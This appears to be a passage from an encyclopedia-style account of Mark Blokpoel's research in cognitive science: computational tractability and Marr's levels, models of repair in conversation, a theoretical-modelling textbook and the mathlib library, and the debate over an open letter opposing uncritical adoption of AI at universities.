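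The larger difficulty is that the theorems concern a process that must succeed in every possible environment, while evolution only had to succeed in those that existed. Rich and colleagues accepted that the real world may be "friendly", both to evolution and to the minds it produces, but wanted theorists to explain how. They guessed that evolution did only part of the adapting and left minds able to configure their own strategies. Their demand is reasonable when a theory relies on evolution to explain tractability, but it is a weaker challenge to a psychologist who only claims that people use a certain heuristic, whatever its origin.

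### How closely the levels should match

A proof that a function is hard to compute counts against a theory of the mind only if the theory says the mind computes that function. In the commentary *Sculpting Computational‐Level Models* (2018), Blokpoel used Marr's three levels to argue that the algorithm must compute exactly the function at the computational level, and that the brain must carry out exactly that algorithm. Blokpoel reasoned that explanations at different levels would then agree, and that each constraint on the function would rule out some algorithms and some ways for the brain to work. Blokpoel compared the modeller to a sculptor who chisels away excess marble.

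Cooper and Peebles (2017) agreed in their reply, *On the relation between Marr’s levels*, that the function should be consistent across levels, but called exact implementation "unnecessarily restrictive". They argued that requiring it would force theorists to put lower-level concerns into the computational level, which would become too complicated and lose its distinct role. They proposed another way of relating the levels that they considered equally rigorous.

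Suppose a psychologist proposes that a person who multiplies in their head computes a × b. The person gets 24 × 12 right but has too little memory for 4,738 × 6,291, so they round the numbers to 4,700 and 6,300 and answer 29,610,000 instead of 29,806,758. On Blokpoel's view, the theory has to change because the proposed function does not match the person's method. The psychologist could limit the theory to numbers of one or two digits. This would be useful chiselling, because it would keep the methods that give exact products for small numbers and exclude any that don't.

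But limiting the theory leaves the answers to larger problems unexplained. To explain them too, the psychologist would have to include the rounding in the function, making it "the product of a and b, each rounded to two significant figures". Cooper and Peebles's objection is strongest here. The person rounds because their memory is limited, which is a matter for the lower levels, and the new function no longer shows that the person is trying to multiply. A psychologist could instead keep a × b at the top and explain the error at the algorithmic level.

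Giving up exactness, however, would cause a problem for Blokpoel's research. If a mind can count as computing a function while often returning something else, a proof that the function is intractable no longer counts against the theory, because the mind may be doing something easier. Blokpoel's master's thesis had answered appeals to approximation in much the same way. Anyone proposing a looser relation between the levels would have to say how far the two may differ before drawing any conclusion about tractability from it.

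### Asking for clarification

The work on repair is about a different way to save computation, which is to let the other person help. Suppose a shelf holds a plain blue cup and a blue cup with a lid, and somebody asks for "the blue one". A listener can work out that the speaker probably means the plain cup, because "the one with the lid" would have been a clearer way to ask for the other. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. The listener has to consider what the speaker would have said in other cases, and this becomes more demanding when each person also reasons about the other's reasoning. Instead of working it out, the listener can ask which cup the speaker means.

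Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) compared the two strategies using simulated conversations and complexity analysis in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*. Pragmatic agents reasoned about their partners, while other agents could signal that they had not understood and resolve the problem with their partners over further turns. The researchers measured how often the agents succeeded, how much they had to compute and how much interaction they needed. Agents with a simple repair mechanism could be more efficient than pragmatic agents because they computed less, but their conversations were longer.

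Van Arkel and colleagues found that repair reduced computation but required more interaction. They also found that efficiency depended heavily on the exact repair mechanism, so the result does not show that asking is generally better than thinking. However, *Mm, Wat?* (2025), a paper on detecting repair requests in dialogue, cites the simulations as evidence that repair reduces both computation and interaction.

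In a master's thesis at Groningen, *How do people resolve misunderstanding in conversation through repair?*, Van Arkel (2021) modelled listeners who check a possible interpretation, for example by asking, "At the market?" The two people in the model start with different beliefs about the world, and repair leads to belief revision that brings them closer together. A later Radboud thesis, *Does non-stoic belief revision explain how people reach mutual understanding in conversation?*, objected that in this model the person who asks never changes their mind, while the one who answers is gullible. In its simulations, both people could revise their beliefs, and they still moved towards mutual understanding.

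A model that works in researchers' simulations may still be too slow on larger cases. Van de Braak, de Haan and colleagues examined this problem in *Intractability of Bayesian belief-updating during communication* (2022). In their example, a friend asks for "the dragonfruit". You don't know the word, so you ask whether they mean the orange fruit in the bowl, and they reply, "no, the pink one". You can now pass the right fruit, but you still have to work out what "dragonfruit" means. All dragonfruits might be pink, or only this one, or the shape might matter more than the colour. The number of possible updates grows exponentially with the number of features.

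Van de Braak and colleagues proved that leading models of communication are intractable when they have to update beliefs in this way, and that the result holds for several variants. They concluded that these models cannot yet explain how people communicate so smoothly. Their one-page abstract does not identify a constraint that would make the updating tractable. Perhaps people consider only a few features when they learn a word, but a theory would then have to explain how they pick the relevant ones. Zeppi and Blokpoel had met the same problem of relevance in goal inference.

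## Teaching theoretical modelling, the assistant professorship and a position on AI, 2020 to 2026

The complexity proofs all begin with a theory already written as a function. Most psychological theories are stated in words, and psychologists are rarely trained to turn them into functions. Blokpoel and van Rooij had taught this skill, called theoretical modelling, for about ten years when they began publishing their teaching material in 2020.

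### Verbal and Formal

In *Formalizing verbal theories*, Van Rooij and Blokpoel (2020) teach the method through conversations between two invented characters. Verbal knows the phenomenon and has intuitions about it, while Formal knows mathematics and computation. One researcher can play both parts, or a team can divide them.

Blokpoel and van Rooij (2021) use the same pair in their free online textbook, *Theoretical modeling for cognitive science and psychology*. In Chapter 1, Verbal suspects that the grass is always greener on the other side. Formal writes g(s) for the greenness of side s and restates the claim as g(s₁) > g(s₂) for any two sides. Swapping the sides gives g(s₂) > g(s₁). The two inequalities cannot both be true, so Formal declares the intuition false.

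Verbal could object that the saying is about how grass looks from where one stands. Let g(s, v) be how green side s looks to someone on side v. The claim is then g(s, v) > g(v, v) whenever s and v differ, which is consistent because each side can look greener from the other. Formal has refuted only one reading of the saying, but nobody had a reason to notice that there were two until Formal wrote it down.

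### Choosing whom to invite

The tutorial's running example, Selecting Invitees, is about how a host draws up a guest list. Suppose Verbal's theory is that hosts want plenty of guests who like one another, and not too many guests whom they themselves dislike. Formal needs to know what goes into the decision:

- P, the people the host could invite
- L and D, the people in P whom the host likes and dislikes, with everybody in exactly one of the two groups
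- like, a function that returns true or false for any two people, depending on whether they like each other
- k, a limit

The output is G, the group of guests. Verbal still has to say what k limits and what makes one guest list better than another. On a companion website, van Rooij and Blokpoel published programs for three possible answers, versions 4 to 6 of the theory:

| Version | Limit | Quantity the host maximises |
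|---|---|---|
| 4 | At most k disliked guests | Guests + pairs of guests who like each other |
| 5 | None | Liked guests + guests + pairs of guests who like each other |
| 6 | At most k pairs of guests who do not like each other | Liked guests + guests |

In symbols, version 4 returns a G ⊆ P with |G ∩ D| ≤ k that maximises |G| + |X|, where X is the set of pairs in G who like each other and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set.

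Suppose a host likes Ana, Ben and Cem but dislikes Dov. The first three like one another, while Dov gets on only with Cem. If k is 0, version 4 leaves Dov out because the host dislikes him, and version 6 leaves him out because he would clash with Ana and Ben. If Ana and Ben came to like Dov, version 6 would put him on the list, but version 4 would still leave him off. A psychologist could give people choices like these to see which version they follow.

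The formulas also have consequences that Verbal probably did not want. In version 5, each extra guest raises the total by at least one and nothing lowers it, so the host invites everybody, regardless of who likes whom. In version 4, for the same reason, the host always invites as many disliked people as the limit k allows, although Verbal presumably meant k only as the most the host would tolerate. Formal could fix this by making each disliked guest lower the total.

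The versions differ in difficulty too. Version 5 requires no search, since the answer is always the whole of P. Version 6 is NP-hard because, when the host likes everybody and k is 0, it becomes Maximum Clique, the well-known hard problem of finding the largest group in which everyone likes everyone else. Version 4 is similarly hard because the host has to find the k disliked people who add the most friendly pairs. The programs on the Computational Cognitive Science group's website try every guest list, which means 16 lists for four people and more than a billion for 30. Two theories that sound almost alike can therefore differ in whether a mind could carry them out.

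### The textbook, the courses and the present post

The textbook is for students and researchers with little or no training in theory or modelling. It teaches them to break a capacity into components, clarify concepts, formalise ideas, prove what follows from them and simulate the result. It does not survey existing models or focus on one type, such as neural networks. In the first chapter, Blokpoel and van Rooij complain that psychologists came to use significance testing for every problem and neglected theory as a result. Their alternative builds on Blokpoel's comparison of the modeller to a sculptor, who follows no fixed procedure and decides on the next step by looking at the half-finished piece.

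The material grew out of a Radboud course, Computational & Formal Modeling. Hundreds of bachelor's students in artificial intelligence, and dozens from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, had taken it by the time Blokpoel and van Rooij wrote their acknowledgements. The two had also run workshops for Radboud's social psychologists and for a group that studies mental disorders. In November 2021 they presented the subject to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig, with an online talk by van Rooij and a practical workshop (MPI CBS, *Tools for theory*, 2021).

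Blokpoel coordinates a teaching collaboration between Radboud's artificial intelligence programme and the cognitive science programme at Aarhus University in Denmark. It-vest, a partnership of Danish universities, helps fund it. One product is an online workshop for master's students and PhD candidates, which the Computational Cognitive Science group scheduled from 2 September to 17 October. The year was probably 2024, when those dates fall on the weekdays given in the schedule. Participants read the first chapters, formalised theories in two three-hour sessions and received written feedback. For the final exercise, each participant chose a paper, which could come from their own field. Natalia Scharfenberg, a PhD candidate in the group, coordinated the workshop.

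Blokpoel was already an assistant professor at the time of that workshop. The post is in Radboud's Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence. Radboud lists three research themes for Blokpoel. The work on goals, signals and repair falls under inference in communication, and the teaching material belongs with the other two, formal theory and meta-methodology.

### mathlib

A simulation is evidence about a theory only if the program correctly implements the theory. Blokpoel (2024) presented *mathlib*, a software library meant to make this easy to check. It extends the programming language Scala with sets, graphs and other mathematical objects, and is unrelated to the library of the same name for the proof checker Lean.

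Blokpoel illustrates the idea with a program that finds the longest word in a set. An ordinary version goes through the words one at a time and stores the longest so far in a variable, overwriting it when it finds a longer one. A reader has to follow the variable through the loop to be sure that the program works. With mathlib, the central line is argMax(words, f), which looks almost exactly like the mathematical expression for "the word that maximises f".

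A larger example is coherence theory, which Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt put forward in 1998 to explain how people arrive at a consistent set of beliefs:

- Input: a network of beliefs in which positive links join beliefs that fit together and negative links join beliefs that conflict, each link with a weight.
- Output: a choice of "true" or "false" for every belief that maximises the total weight of the satisfied links.

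A positive link is satisfied when both beliefs get the same value, and a negative link when they get different values. "It rains" and "I am wearing shorts" have a negative link, so accepting one and rejecting the other adds the link's weight to the total. Blokpoel's program has a separate function for each part of this definition, and the paper shows the formulas and the code side by side. The program is slow because it tries every combination of true and false. Blokpoel accepts this and leaves efficiency to other libraries.

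An example in the textbook's *Chapter 9* shows why line-by-line comparison is useful. Pizza Toppings takes a set of toppings T, a budget b and a cost for each topping, and returns a selection T′ that the customer can afford. The formula first appears with the sum of costs running over the whole menu, T, instead of T′. Under that formula, a customer with €5 could buy nothing from a menu whose toppings cost €20 altogether. The program adds up the costs of only the selected toppings, which is clearly the intended meaning, and a later formula in the chapter corrects the mistake. The theory gives no reason to prefer one affordable selection over another, so the program has to pick one at random, and a pizza with no toppings counts as a correct answer.

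Blokpoel also promises that code written with mathlib will last, because a program can specify the exact versions of Scala and mathlib that it needs. But the textbook's interactive examples ran on an outside website, ScalaFiddle, and stopped working when it closed. Readers can still run the code by installing the software themselves.

### The open letter and the position paper

The textbook is meant to turn readers into active partners in a scientific conversation, and Blokpoel and van Rooij say explicitly that they do not want people to consume it passively. A similar idea of education lies behind the group's stand on AI. Guest, van Rooij and colleagues (2025), in an *Open Letter* to Dutch universities dated 27 June, wrote that academic training should develop the skill of dealing with new problems and is not about solving problems as quickly as possible. Olivia Guest is a computational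 cognitive scientist in Blokpoel's department. Blokpoel signed the letter as an assistant professor and is one of the signatories named beneath the text. They asked universities to:

- resist the introduction of AI in their own software systems
- ban AI for student assignments, as they ban essay mills
- stop normalising the industry's hype
- protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in teaching and research
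- keep scholarly discussion of AI free of conflicts of interest from industry funding, with reasoned refusal always an option

The letter has 2,078 signatures. In July 2026 Guest wrote that Radboud's executive board had still not replied.

Guest, Suarez and sixteen colleagues, including Blokpoel, developed the case in a position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in the journal *Digital Culture & Education* in 2026. They compare the AI industry to the tobacco and petroleum industries, whose reasoning universities also once accepted. They argue that a phrase like "generative AI" serves to dazzle people and hinders discussion. They also reject the common assumptions that everyone must embrace the future, that this wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that all students either cheat with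 AI or need it. In the preprint, they objected that software companies had added chatbots to products such as Microsoft Office without giving staff or students a say.

Guest and van Rooij explained the argument in a Radboud University news item, *‘Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary’*. Guest recalled that tobacco companies had cited university research they subsidised as proof that their products were healthy. Van Rooij said that the AI industry now funds much academic research on AI, which risks distorting the results in the same way. Guest also warned that students who learn through automation, without learning how things work, will be unable to solve problems when something breaks.

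Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubted that there was any uncritical adoption to oppose. Downes (2025) called AI the most criticised technology of his career. He also thought the paper attacked the wrong target, and that defending values such as openness and inclusion directly would do more for them. The first point misses part of the paper's complaint, which is about employers, who can install a technology even when people criticise it loudly. The second is a fair question of tactics, though several of the letter's demands, including the one on academic freedom, defend those values.

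Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply written with the help of ChatGPT, shares the worry about uncritical use but objects that the paper treats all use as uncritical. It describes students who question a chatbot about statistical models, practise arguing with it, or use it to get into difficult texts before reading the originals. Its author, who is not a native speaker of English, uses AI to polish prose so that reviewers judge the ideas and not the fluency. The objection has some force against the open letter, which asks for a ban on AI in assignments however carefully students use it. The disagreement is partly about evidence. A ban would hinder learning if reading a simplified version helps a student understand a hard text, but if the point of the exercise was to work through that text, the simplified version lets the student skip it. Which of these applies could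 well differ from one exercise to the next.

### Can AI do academic work?

The Radboud news item also quotes the researchers as saying that AI "is not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". That statement no longer holds. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released another later the same day. Researchers in complexity theory, Blokpoel's field, had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ.

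It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, the determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in n, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. The Anthropic proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(log^(4/3) n) operations, ignoring constants, and the OpenAI proof gives a slightly weaker bound of exp(log^(5/4) n). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, though more slowly than 2^n. Neither proof settles whether P and NP differ.

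The proofs also weaken the open letter's third demand, to the extent that it relies on the claim that these technologies lack the capacities their makers advertise. They have no bearing on who pays for research, whether students lose skills or whether staff may refuse to use AI. Better systems may even increase the worry about skills, because students have more reason to hand an assignment to a system that does it well.

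### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Some of Blokpoel's colleagues have used the same kind of mathematics to make a much stronger claim about what AI can do. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich argued that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. Blokpoel is not an author of the paper, but the open letter he signed lists it among its resources.

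They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learning method receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and must find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance. If five out of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, so the program must do a little better than that. The method doesn't always have to work, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

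The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable. Given inputs with true-or-false labels, the task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem, because one could run it on the labelled inputs and check whether the resulting program beats chance. So no such method can exist unless the first problem is easier than computer scientists believe.

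Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objected that the proof needs a method that can learn from any data, whereas human behaviour is a special kind of data. Photographs have a regular structure, and people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could learn well from such data and still fail on the artificial examples in the proof. Guerzhoy added that one could replace human-like intelligence with "image recognition in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so since 2012. The objection later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

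The objection succeeds against the claim to have proved that human-like AI is intractable. It has the same form as Blokpoel's 2010 defence of Bayesian models, which depended on the inputs that people actually meet. Repairing the proof would require defining mathematically what human behaviour is like and showing that learning remains hard for data of that kind. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and proving that would require such a definition too.

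Guerzhoy (2026) later made an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, Guerzhoy argued, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. In their work on evolved heuristics, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues had allowed for another possibility, that real-world problems are easier than the worst case. Guerzhoy's own point about photographs and chess suggests the same.
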